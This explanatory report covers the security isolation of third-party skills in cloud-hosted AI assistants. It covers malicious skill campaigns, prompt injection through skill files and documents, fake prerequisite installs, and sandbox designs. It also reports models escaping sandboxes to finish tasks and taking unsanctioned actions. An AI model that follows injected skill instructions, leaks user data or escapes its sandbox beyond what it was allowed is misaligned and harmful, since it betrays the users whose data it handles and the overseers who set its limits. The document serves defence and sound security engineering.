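# Security isolation of third-party skills in cloud-hosted AI assistants

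## Skills, plugins and the places their code can run

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is a program built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Users and developers can extend an assistant with skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that the assistant loads to do one kind of task, such as filling in forms or preparing slides. A third-party skill is one that neither the user nor the provider (the company that runs the assistant and its servers) wrote. Some assistants run a skill's scripts on the user's own computer. Others run them on the provider's servers inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. Security isolation means enforcing those limits so that a careless or malicious skill does little damage.

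Hosting companies have long run strangers' code, so part of this engineering is familiar. Skills are newer in that they also contain instructions for a language model to follow, and sandboxing a skill's scripts does not stop bad instructions from misleading the model.

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper finds a skill called invoice-reader in a public marketplace. It extracts supplier names, amounts and due dates from PDF invoices, as its description says, and does this well, but its author also wrote it to steal data. How much the author can steal depends largely on where the code runs and what else the bookkeeper has connected to the assistant.

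### What a skill contains and how it loads

A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public standard for the format, requires the folder to contain only one file, named SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what it does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restriction on their form. Authors can add separate folders for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. Invoice-reader, for example, might contain a page of instructions, a Python script that extracts text from a PDF, and a list of tax codes.

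A skill is broader than a tool, which is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search. It also differs from a prompt template, which is stock text with no rule for when to apply it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) make these distinctions in *SoK*, a survey of research on skills, and add that a skill persists from one session to the next, whereas a plan usually serves a single session. This persistence is convenient for attackers as well as users.

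Assistants load skills in three stages because the model's context, meaning all the text it reads when it decides what to do next, has limited room. *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's documentation for the format it created, gives the size of each stage in tokens, the word fragments in which models count text. At startup, only the name and description of each installed skill enter the context, at about 100 tokens per skill. When the bookkeeper asks for the total on an invoice and the model judges that invoice-reader fits, the full text of SKILL.md enters too, ideally under 5,000 tokens. Other files stay on disk until the instructions point to them. Reference files then enter the context as text, while scripts run and add only their output.

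When the model runs a script, the source code never enters its context. Anthropic designed skills this way to save context, and *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a script that lists the form fields in a PDF without either the script or the PDF passing through the model. The same design lets a malicious author hide what a script does. Invoice-reader's script can return a correct table of amounts while also trying to copy the invoice somewhere else, and the model receives only the table. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that "the agent sees a result without seeing what produced it." The model can open a script and read it as text, and Anthropic suggests that authors make clear which scripts are meant to be run and which are meant to be read as reference, but ordinary loading doesn't include reading the scripts.

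The skill's author also influences the second stage, because the model chooses a skill by comparing the request with a description the author wrote. No mechanism checks that description against the skill's instructions.

### The parts around the model

A language model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. A separate program, the agent loop, passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and adds the results to the context for the next round. Commands and scripts run in the sandbox, or on the user's machine if there is no sandbox. Connectors let the assistant act in another service, such as email or cloud storage, with the user's permission.

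When the bookkeeper uses invoice-reader, the loop first sends the model the bookkeeper's request and the descriptions of the installed skills. The model responds with a request for SKILL.md, which the loop fetches. Based on the instructions in that file, the model then requests a run of the extraction script. The script runs in the sandbox, and the loop adds its output to the context. By the time the model writes its reply, the skill's author has supplied three of the texts in the context (the description, the instructions and the script's output) and the program that handled the invoice.

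A few terms cover most of what can go wrong along the way:

- **Host compromise** is an attacker gaining control of the host, the machine on which a skill or its sandbox runs. From inside a sandbox this takes a sandbox escape, in which the code gains access to the host or to another customer's environment.
- **Command and control**, or C2, is a two-way channel by which an attacker sends orders to compromised code and receives the results. With one, invoice-reader's author could decide next month what to look for.
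- **Exfiltration** is sending data out to someone who should not have it. It needs traffic in one direction only, and a single invoice may be worth the trouble.
- **Prompt injection** is text placed in the model's context that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It breaks no software. The text can sit in SKILL.md, in a script's output, or in an invoice that some third person sent.

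### Three places for third-party code

**The user's machine.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs in the user's terminal. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) warns that an add-on installed there gets full access to the terminal, the local files and the environment variables. Developers often keep passwords in such variables. Anthropic also tells users that an installed plugin can run code with their privileges, whichever marketplace it came from. If the bookkeeper runs invoice-reader this way, its script can read every file the bookkeeper's account can open and has the same network access as any other program on the computer. The provider receives only what enters the model's context, which is less than the script can read.

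Users can narrow this access. Anthropic added file and network isolation to Claude Code in October 2025 (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). By default, isolated commands can write only to the working folder and reach only approved domains, but they can still read most of the computer (Anthropic, *Sandboxing*). If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows only a warning and runs the commands without a sandbox.

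In **the provider's sandbox**, the script can read the files that the user or the assistant has put there, but it cannot reach the bookkeeper's laptop. The provider holds all the data. Anthropic keeps skill definitions and execution data under its standard retention policy, and its zero-data-retention arrangements do not cover skills. According to OpenAI's *Skills*, OpenAI discards the files in a hosted container when the container expires or is deleted.

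Whether a skill's author sees any data depends on how data can leave the environment where the skill runs, which varies even within one company. Skills on the Claude API, which developers use to build on the model, run in a container with no network access. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer and business product, a skill may have full, partial or no network access, depending on user and administrator settings.

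Some add-ons run on their author's server and leave no code with the user or the provider. The assistant sends a request over the internet and the server answers it. Remote servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, work this way. Pluto Security, a security firm, describes them as running on third-party infrastructure that the user signs in to. The author cannot access the user's laptop, but by design receives whatever the model puts into the request. A malicious invoice reader built this way could obtain an invoice without a break-in, because the model could send it when the user asks for the amount due. The user cannot inspect the code on the server, and the author can change it at any time.

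These arrangements can be combined. A skill's script can run in a provider's sandbox and, if the sandbox has open network access, still send the invoice to the author's server.

### One skill file, several deployments

The SKILL.md format does not specify where a skill's code runs. Li and colleagues point out that the same file runs in a sandbox on the Claude API and with full local privileges under Claude Code. The skill's author does not have to adapt it, because Claude Code accepts every header field in the standard. OpenAI also uses one format for both a hosted container and a shell on the developer's own machine.

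According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, recent versions of Claude Code download the skills enabled on a user's claude.ai account into terminal sessions signed in with that account. The bookkeeper might enable invoice-reader in the browser, where it runs on Anthropic's servers, and later find it on the laptop without having installed it there.

A skill's instructions can contain commands that Anthropic's Claude Code runs before the model sees the text. In a cloud session Claude Code runs them on the grounds that the session is in an isolated container. In an ordinary terminal session it passes a downloaded skill's commands to the model as plain text. This is a sensible precaution, but it applies only to commands embedded in the instructions, not to the scripts in the skill's folder.

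Skills therefore run in a sandbox in some products but not in others, so anyone judging a claim that they are sandboxed needs to know which product and settings it refers to.

### From ChatGPT plugins to Agent Skills

Skills are the third widely used way of adding abilities to an assistant, and each change of mechanism moved some of the risk. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in 2023. A plugin came with a machine-readable list of operations and their parameters, and the model could call only those operations. The code ran on the plugin operator's server, and every plugin had to pass a review before it appeared in the store. Few people wrote or used plugins. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and closed the system on 9 April.

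Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers would not have to build a separate integration for each pairing of application and tool. Connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N integrations, and a shared protocol removes most of that work. MCP kept the typed operations but dropped the central review, and it let servers run on the user's machine as well as remotely.

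Agent Skills followed in October 2025, and Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Skills replaced the typed interface with prose, so anyone who can describe a procedure can publish one. Several dozen products have adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Public marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of skills, the major marketplaces require no security review, and attackers have already used public marketplaces.

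Anthropic's *Plugins reference* uses "plugin" in a newer sense, for a Claude Code bundle that can contain skills, MCP servers and other components. Such a bundle has little in common with a ChatGPT plugin.

Li and colleagues compared the three mechanisms on nine dimensions, seven of which appear below. "Mitigated" means the design itself prevents the exposure. "Partial" means a control exists but works only if the client software behaves correctly. "Exposed" means nothing enforces a limit, and "critical" means the design also makes the exposure worse, for example by hiding it from the user.

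| Dimension | Who settles it | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of instructions from data | Specification | Mitigated | Partial | Critical |
| Binding declaration of what the add-on accesses | Specification | Mitigated | Partial | Exposed |
| Extent and duration of the user's approval | Specification | Mitigated | Exposed | Critical |
| Where the code runs | Each runtime | Mitigated | Partial to exposed | Partial to exposed |
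| Isolation while it runs | Each runtime | Mitigated | Partial to exposed | Partial to critical |
| Breadth of permissions | Each runtime | Mitigated | Partial to exposed | Partial to critical |
| Review before publication | Marketplace | Mitigated | Exposed | Exposed |

The second column is the useful one for a builder. Whatever the specification settles is the same in every product that follows the standard. Each runtime (the software that loads and runs the skill) decides the rest, so those rows show ranges. A provider with a good sandbox can achieve the better end of the range in each of the three runtime rows, but it cannot by itself make skill authors declare what their code needs.

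Two of the grades deserve some caution. ChatGPT plugins score "mitigated" for isolation because no plugin code ran on the user's machine. The grade does not cover what the plugin's operator did with the data it received, which may be the bigger worry for a bookkeeper with confidential invoices. The published specification does not give a skill's instructions "operator level" authority over the user's later requests, although the "critical" grade for user approval rests partly on the claim that it does. OpenAI gives skill instructions the same priority as any other user input, and it lets developers pin a skill to a numbered version. A runtime can therefore fix more of the problems in this row than the table suggests. The rest of the criticism is still valid, because nothing in the standard ties the user's approval to the version of the skill they approved.

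The missing declaration is harder to work around. No field in the header lists the files a skill reads or the addresses it contacts. An optional field called "compatibility" can mention a need for internet access, but only in non-binding free text. Another optional field, "allowed-tools", only approves the listed tools in advance in Claude Code and leaves every other tool callable, despite its name. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building assistants, ignores the field. The programmer Simon Willison, writing a day after the specification's release, admired its brevity but called it "quite heavily under-specified" (Willison, 2025).

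The provider has to decide which files and network addresses invoice-reader may reach, but the folder contains only a name, a sentence or two of description and some code. If the script tries to contact an outside address, the provider has no declaration from the author to check the request against.

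## Working out what moving a skill to the provider's servers protects

A provider therefore has to make its own list of what an attacker might want and which of those things a skill could reach from where it runs. Much of that list can come from past attacks. Throughout 2026, criminals published malicious skills in public marketplaces, and the campaigns that researchers documented mainly targeted people who run an assistant on their own computers.

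### What malicious skills have stolen from users' machines

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute commands, change files and make network requests. Its users get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where, in early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish. On 1 February, the security firm Koi disclosed an attack campaign on ClawHub, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised their skills as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and Google Workspace helpers, with professional-looking documentation. Under the heading "Prerequisites", they instructed users to install a helper program that was actually malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can buy for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), it takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram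 chats, SSH keys (files that let a developer log in to servers) and documents from the desktop.

A few of the skills worked more like invoice-reader. Two contained a working market-search script with a hidden command about 180 lines in, so ordinary use of the skill gave the attacker control of the machine. Another, presented as a weather tool, read the assistant's configuration file, which held keys for paid AI services, and sent the contents to an outside address.

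Published counts for ClawHavoc range from 341 skills to 1,184, mostly because the teams counted different things. Koi audited the 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. *ClawHavoc*, by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, gives 1,184 as of 5 February, which includes every malicious package that had ever appeared on ClawHub, even those already taken down. Twelve accounts had uploaded them, one of which uploaded 677. Koi's later figure, 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700 on 16 February, reflects growth, because the firm kept scanning as the marketplace expanded. Some of the newer malicious skills were disguised as PDF tools.

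The number of malicious skills an audit finds depends on its method as well as its date. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of risks for language-model applications and identified only 49 as likely malicious.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a different kind of campaign, which an attacker ran in July 2026 on skills.sh, a registry operated by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker set up a look-alike of the GitHub organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied its skills. The copies were harmless at first and collected installs from 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with an instruction to download and run a program. That program checked more than 100 file locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. The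 main skill files described only legitimate tasks. Assistants open secondary files only when they need them, so the attacker could put the command in a file that a reviewer could easily skip.

By 2 August the family of skills showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs does not know the number of victims, and the install count is a poor guide to it. Vercel counts installs rather than people, and the total combines several skills, many of which refer to one another. An install also led to theft only if the malicious code ran. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of the report, but users had to delete the copies on their own machines, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

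The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Defenders spotted each package within two hours, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious.

In late November the security firm AIR Security disclosed another campaign, TrojanPony, which used altered copies of popular skills that still did their original job. The Chinese news report *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, from IT之家, describes malware that stays on Windows computers after a restart. It gives a total of 487 affected code repositories, 413 of them surviving copies of the malicious skills.

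### How many skills are malicious

The most widely quoted prevalence figure, 26.1%, is the share of skills in which an automated scan found at least one weakness, not the share that are malicious. It comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, published in January 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and dead links, which left 31,132. The scan flagged 8,126 of these.

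The team's definition of a weakness covers deliberate theft, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because the scanner cannot reliably distinguish them. A script that installs a software library without fixing its version counts, since somebody could later tamper with the library, but an honest author can easily make that mistake. Security-testing skills had the highest rate of weaknesses, 67.4%, partly because such tools are meant to probe for passwords. Patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent appeared in 5.2% of the skills.

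*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, ran suspicious skills to check whether they were malicious. The researchers started with 98,380 skills and used pattern matching to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in a monitored container with planted fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of those as malicious, which is 0.16% of the starting set.

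That is a minimum, because each run lasted at most a minute and skills that matched no pattern never ran. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks that became visible only over several sessions. The same share of all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would add nearly 80 more.

The security company ESET found a rate of a similar order of magnitude in a larger collection. Its *Attackers Are Turning AI to Their Advantage in South Africa* (2026) reports more than 3,000 malicious skills among about 900,000, or roughly one in 300. ESET rated around 25,000 as suspicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Automated scanners also disagree. In *Context Matters* (2026), at least one of five scanners flagged 19.29% of the skills on skills.sh, but all five flagged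 only 33 skills.

Even if only 0.16% to one in 300 public skills are malicious, a provider that lets users run any of 100,000 skills would be exposed to about 160 to 330 malicious ones. The rate on ClawHub in early February was far higher, at about 12% by Koi's count. A provider should therefore assume that its sandbox will run hostile code.

### The invoice skill on a laptop

Suppose invoice-reader uses techniques from these campaigns. While its script reads the invoice, it looks for passwords and keys, copies documents, and tries to install a program that starts whenever the computer does. SKILL.md includes a request that the model pass the script some "background" from the conversation.

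On the bookkeeper's laptop, without a local sandbox, all of this can work because the script has the bookkeeper's own permissions. This may be why few malicious skills do any preparation. Liu and colleagues found that only 7.6% of their 157 confirmed cases searched the file system for targets. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran live ransomware from a skill. One approval from the user had given the skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections.

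A thief who copies the browser's login session from the laptop may also get into the bookkeeper's cloud accounts without triggering a new two-factor check, as Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) explains. If the startup program is installed, deleting invoice-reader does not remove it.

### The same skill in a per-session sandbox

Now the bookkeeper uses the skill in a browser, through a service that runs it on the provider's servers. Claude.ai, for example, runs code in a container that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's own files, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

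The malicious script searches for passwords and keys as before, but the container holds little beyond the invoice, the skill's own files and whatever else the bookkeeper has uploaded in that session. The script could read a payroll spreadsheet uploaded earlier in the conversation. The startup program achieves nothing, because the container disappears when the session ends.

The chat is less clearly protected. The agent loop holds the conversation, and a provider can run that loop outside the sandbox, where the script cannot read it. But the model reads both the conversation and the skill's instructions, so it may follow the request for "background" and pass chat text to the script. Similarly, the script has no password for the bookkeeper's mailbox, but a misled model can use the email connector on the attacker's behalf, as a later section explains.

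The table compares running a skill on a laptop with running it on the provider's servers. It assumes that the laptop has no sandbox and that the provider starts a new container for each session, with none of the user's credentials inside.

| Asset | Skill on the laptop | Skill in the provider's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords | Reachable | Out of reach |
| SSH keys | Reachable | Out of reach |
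| Other files on the laptop | Reachable | Out of reach unless uploaded |
| Persistence after a restart | Possible | Not possible on the laptop; the container ends with the session |
| Uploaded documents | Reachable | Reachable |
| Chat text | Reachable through the model or from saved logs | Reachable through the model |
| Connected accounts | Reachable with stolen logins or through the model | Reachable through the model |
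| Other customers' data | Out of reach | Reachable if isolation fails |
| Provider's internal systems | No special access | Reachable if isolation fails |

### What the attacker loses and what stays exposed

The first four rows show the main benefit. The malware in the July campaign looked in specific places in the user's home and project folders. In a provider's container, those places hold none of the user's data, so the same program would have collected almost nothing. Running the skill there also prevents the lasting implant on the laptop.

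This protection holds only while the code runs in the container. Antiy CERT notes that the ClawHavoc attackers avoided downloads through OpenClaw and persuaded users to install the malware themselves. A skill on the provider's servers can try the same trick by having the model display a message that invoices will open only after the bookkeeper installs a small helper program on the laptop. If the bookkeeper complies, the malware runs outside the sandbox and the first four assets are exposed again.

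In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub relied on a fake prerequisite that the user or the assistant had to install. The sandbox contains the result only if the assistant does the installing. A provider therefore has good reason to warn users whenever a skill leads the assistant to recommend installing software on their own computers.

Documents that the user supplies remain exposed because the skill needs them to do its job. An invoice can contain names, bank details and prices, which are all some attackers want. Deleting the container afterwards does not recover a copy that has already been sent elsewhere. Only the network controls can stop a copy from leaving, and such controls have failed before. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an unintended path from ChatGPT's isolated code environment to the internet,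 through which a single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files.

### What the provider takes on

A malicious skill on a laptop mainly harms the person who installed it. On shared servers, the same code runs near other customers' sessions and inside the provider's network, so it could also harm people who never installed it. The provider accepts this risk in exchange for keeping the code off the user's machine.

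Anthropic calls the result "a more traditional threat model" for claude.ai. It writes that "we're protecting our own infrastructure and each tenant from one another", where a tenant is one of several customers sharing the infrastructure. Most of its security work before launch went into network configuration, authentication between internal services, and the software that manages the containers. For isolation, it used gVisor, an established tool described in the next section, and focused its review on the newer parts its engineers had built around it.

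This arrangement has advantages. A provider can employ specialists in separating customers from one another. It can also disable a bad skill or repair a flaw in one place, whereas the July campaign left copies on an unknown number of machines.

The weak points are often shared services and stored files, and a strong container does not protect those by itself. Three incidents from 2026 illustrate this:

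- **A shared service.** In ChatGPT's sandbox, containers belonging to different accounts could all reach an internal service for delivering software packages. Check Point Research's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) explains how the service unintentionally let those containers communicate. An attacker could run hidden tasks in a victim's session and use the victim's connected tools.
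- **Files left on a shared machine.** Activepieces is a platform for building AI workflows. A user who could write workflows there was able to read and change other tenants' cached files on the same machine, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48499* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The altered code could then run the next time the victim used a workflow. A provider that deletes its containers after each session has to separate its caches as well.
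- **The provider's own systems.** Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its production infrastructure in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's processing pipeline, as Mitchell (2026), in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*, recounts. A hosted skill is likewise a stranger's package that the provider's servers process.

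These cases are the best argument against moving skills to a provider, because one flaw can expose many customers at once. A provider holds far more data than any one laptop, so a single successful attack on it could do more damage than many infected computers. The record so far still favours the move for someone like the bookkeeper, because the ChatGPT and Activepieces entries describe flaws and what an attacker could have done with them, while the campaigns on ClawHub and skills.sh put working malware in front of users.

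### What the customer can no longer check

Moving the code also limits what the customer can see. On a laptop, a user can read the skill's files, keep a fixed version, and watch which addresses the script contacts. In a provider's sandbox, the user can still read the skill if the service offers a download, but cannot inspect the sandbox's settings or the internal services around it.

Companies notice this loss more than individuals do. Many of them run software on every employee's computer to detect suspicious activity. Anthropic reports that corporate customers asked why their software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The isolation that contained the assistant also kept the monitoring software out. Anthropic now offers logs of events afterward, which it concedes are not the same as live monitoring.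 When the code runs on the provider's servers, the customer's monitoring software is on a different machine.

Add-ons that run on their author's server have a similar problem. The security firm Ox Security found that 67% of the MCP servers it examined ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so nobody else could verify the deployed code (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*). A provider's sandbox at least puts the provider between the skill's author and the user's data, but the customer has to trust the provider's account of its own controls.

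The bookkeeper gives up little, since few people use the control they have. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. A company with its own security team gives up more, and can reasonably ask the provider for some control over whether each session gets a new container, which services and caches the containers share with other customers, which credentials they contain, and which logs the company can obtain after an incident.

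## Choosing and configuring the sandbox

The provider settles most of those points when it sets up the sandbox. The most discussed choice is the type of boundary around the code, which can be an ordinary container, a container with a program called gVisor around it, or a microVM (a small virtual machine that starts quickly). Invoice-reader's script would run in any of them, but they differ in how much of the host's software the script can attack.

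### What each boundary shares with the host

A script opens a PDF, starts another program or sends data over a network by making a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so if it mishandles a system call, the calling program may gain the same control.

An ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, uses a Linux feature called namespaces to give invoice-reader's script its own view of the files, running programs and network. The script sees no trace of other customers, but its system calls go straight to the kernel that runs the host and every other container on it. Anthropic warns in its guide to deploying agents securely that a kernel vulnerability could let code escape this way. Operators can make an escape harder by filtering out system calls the script doesn't need and running it without administrator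 rights, but the remaining calls still reach the shared kernel.

gVisor intercepts system calls before they reach the host's kernel and carries out most of them itself, using its own version of the functions Linux would provide. Malicious code would first have to break gVisor, and from there it would have only limited access to the real kernel. The detour makes system calls slower. A script that opens thousands of small files pays for this, while one that reads a single invoice and adds up some amounts hardly does.

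A virtual machine has its own kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host. Lecture notes from Rutgers University point out that code that takes over that kernel still controls only the virtual machine. But the virtual machine depends on the hypervisor, the host software that runs it, and on code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Flaws in either can let an attacker out, so Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor. Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, leaves out unnecessary imitated devices for this reason. According to Anthropic's guide, a Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and has less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. Loading Python and a PDF library takes further time, but with these figures, speed is a weak reason to run third-party code behind a weaker boundary.

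The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which models took unsanctioned actions. It recommends a "robust sandbox", which Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* describes as one that controls what the agent can communicate with, locally and over a network. The NCSC also warned that agents may find weaknesses in their technical controls and escape, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, so the sandbox has to withstand the assistant as well as the skill's author.

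NVIDIA's AI security team advises using virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, with a microVM, a full virtual machine, or a Kata container, which is a container inside its own lightweight virtual machine. Anthropic also accepts gVisor where an operator wants protection from kernel flaws. Both positions are reasons not to run marketplace skills in ordinary containers on a machine that several customers share.

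### What providers publish about their boundaries

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude.ai's per-session containers use gVisor. Amazon uses Firecracker for AgentCore Code Interpreter, an AWS service that runs code for AI agents. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the security firm BeyondTrust found serious fault with other parts of the service but praised the choice of Firecracker and wrote that other vendors of agent services isolate code less well.

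OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation defines a container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine" but doesn't name the technology. Containers normally share the host's kernel, while virtual machines run their own, so the definition leaves unclear which kernel the code runs on. OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for the tool that runs hosted skills, describes a Debian Linux system where commands run without administrator rights and have no outbound network access by default. *From model to agent*, by OpenAI engineers Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), explains that OpenAI's servers fetch a skill's folder, copy it into the container, and give the model the skill's name, description and location.

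Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* notes that Google also runs code on its own servers through the Gemini API. A company considering Google, Microsoft or any other provider should ask which kernel a skill's code runs on and whose code shares that kernel, because the term "sandboxed" doesn't specify either.

### How long a sandbox lives and who shares it

Claude.ai's containers end with the session, but OpenAI's expire only after 20 minutes without use. Any operation on the container resets this timer, so a developer can keep one active by sending it new requests. Installed skills and files stay in place while the container is active. If a firm processes a whole day's invoices in one container, the invoice-reader skill can collect all of them or alter a file that a later request depends on. Developers can delete a container as soon as a job ends, and they should do so when it has run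 third-party skills.

NVIDIA recommends managing the lifetime of a sandbox so that code, secrets and intellectual property do not pile up inside it. Clean-up can fail, however. Anthropic lets business customers run the sandboxes for its hosted agents on their own servers, and Anthropic's *Security model* sets out the customer's duties. One concerns the assistant's stored memory, which the customer's software copies into the sandbox for the session and deletes at the end. If that software stops before deleting the copy, the copy stays in the sandbox, so destroying the whole machine is more reliable than cleaning it up.

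No two users should share a sandbox or the keys that connect it to the rest of the system. In Anthropic's arrangement, one key authorises the customer's servers to collect work from a queue. Anthropic advises customers who run untrusted code to set up a separate environment for each trust boundary, so that a stolen key exposes only one user's sessions.

There is less agreement on whether to separate a single user's skills from one another. OpenAI allows several skills in one container, where invoice-reader's script could read anything a payroll skill had left there. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends in *AST06 — Weak Isolation* that each skill run in its own namespace. Namespaces separate skills only as strongly as ordinary containers do, which is a reasonable compromise inside a microVM that serves one user. An attacker who broke through would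 reach that user's other skills but would still face the microVM's boundary. The drawback is that the agent loop then has to carry files from one skill to the next.

### Files and credentials

Invoice-reader only needs to read one PDF and record a few amounts, but it often gets more access than that. OpenAI, for example, automatically uploads every file in the model's input to the Code Interpreter container, whether or not the skill needs it.

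Operators commonly give a sandbox files by mounting a folder, which makes a folder from outside appear inside. A read-only mount stops the script from changing the original files but not from copying them. Project folders often contain passwords in configuration files, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the files that a task needs. For temporary work, it suggests a file system that exists only in memory and disappears when the container stops. Anthropic also found that in its desktop product, Claude Cowork, a link inside an approved folder can point to a location outside it, so the software has to follow the link before checking the location.

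Mounts that the sandbox can write to are riskier than read-only ones. If the agent loop later reads its own settings or code from a writable mount, the skill can rewrite those files and take over the loop. A safer design gives the skill no shared folder and only one narrow way to hand over results, such as a function that copies a finished file into a separate directory for checking.

The sandbox should contain no credentials. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested a simple agent built on GPT-5.1 in four risky scenarios, ten times each. Without protective measures, the agent went beyond its task in 40% to 100% of runs, including every run of the scenario that left secrets in environment variables. Ten runs per scenario on one older model is thin evidence about models in general, but this limitation matters less for malicious scripts, which can read environment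 variables whatever the model does.

For jobs that require a login, a provider can run a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the real credential as each request leaves. In OpenAI's hosted containers, for example, the model and the code handle only a placeholder such as "$API_KEY". The proxy replaces it with the real value only for approved destinations. A malicious skill then can't steal the credential, but it can still send requests that use it. It can do much less harm with a credential that can only read one supplier list than with one that can edit the accounts.

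### Where the agent loop runs

The agent loop holds the conversation and often the credentials for the model and the connectors. OpenAI runs the loop in its API service, outside the container. The NCSC likewise advises separating the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible.

The first version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine. Any failure while the machine started up left the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop out and kept code execution inside. It judged the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach.

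The old design's one advantage was that everything ran inside the sandbox, so no outside program could grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get a command run without protection. A hosted service can have the benefits of an outside loop without this weakness if the loop can run commands only inside the sandbox.

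The loop also has to treat the sandbox's output as hostile. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the loop as few tools of its own as possible, after finding a product whose loop would run Python code outside the sandbox. They also warn against passing unchecked output to any part of the loop that might execute it, such as a command line or a database query. For invoice-reader, the loop should therefore handle supplier names only as text.

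### Failures around a sound boundary

A sandbox can expose sensitive data even if nobody escapes it. AgentCore Code Interpreter runs under a role, a set of permissions in the customer's AWS account. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit let it read all of the account's file storage, use all of its DynamoDB databases, and retrieve every secret in its password storage service. BeyondTrust attributes this partly to a design that lets different AgentCore components use the same roles. A code interpreter can therefore have permission to fetch passwords, which it doesn't need but a gateway component might.

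BeyondTrust's researchers ran their own code in the microVM of a test account and used its role to list the stored files and read sample customer records and keys. Firecracker's isolation held throughout, but the data left through a gap in the network restrictions, which AWS closed in April 2026 (see the next section).

Exposed control interfaces cause a similar failure. Pasquini and colleagues audited 12 open-source agents that automate security testing and achieved some form of escape to the host in 10. Three of the 12 had no sandbox, so the escapes included seven of the nine agents that had one. The main routes were writable folders shared with the agent loop, control interfaces that accepted commands from the sandbox without checking who sent them, and containers with excessive privileges. Security tools need some of these privileges for low-level network access, but an invoice skill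 doesn't, so a provider can refuse them all and should expect a better result than this sample suggests.

Anthropic gives the example of a proxy it wrote for Cowork to enforce an allowlist, the list of destinations that a sandbox may contact. The list had to include Anthropic's API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

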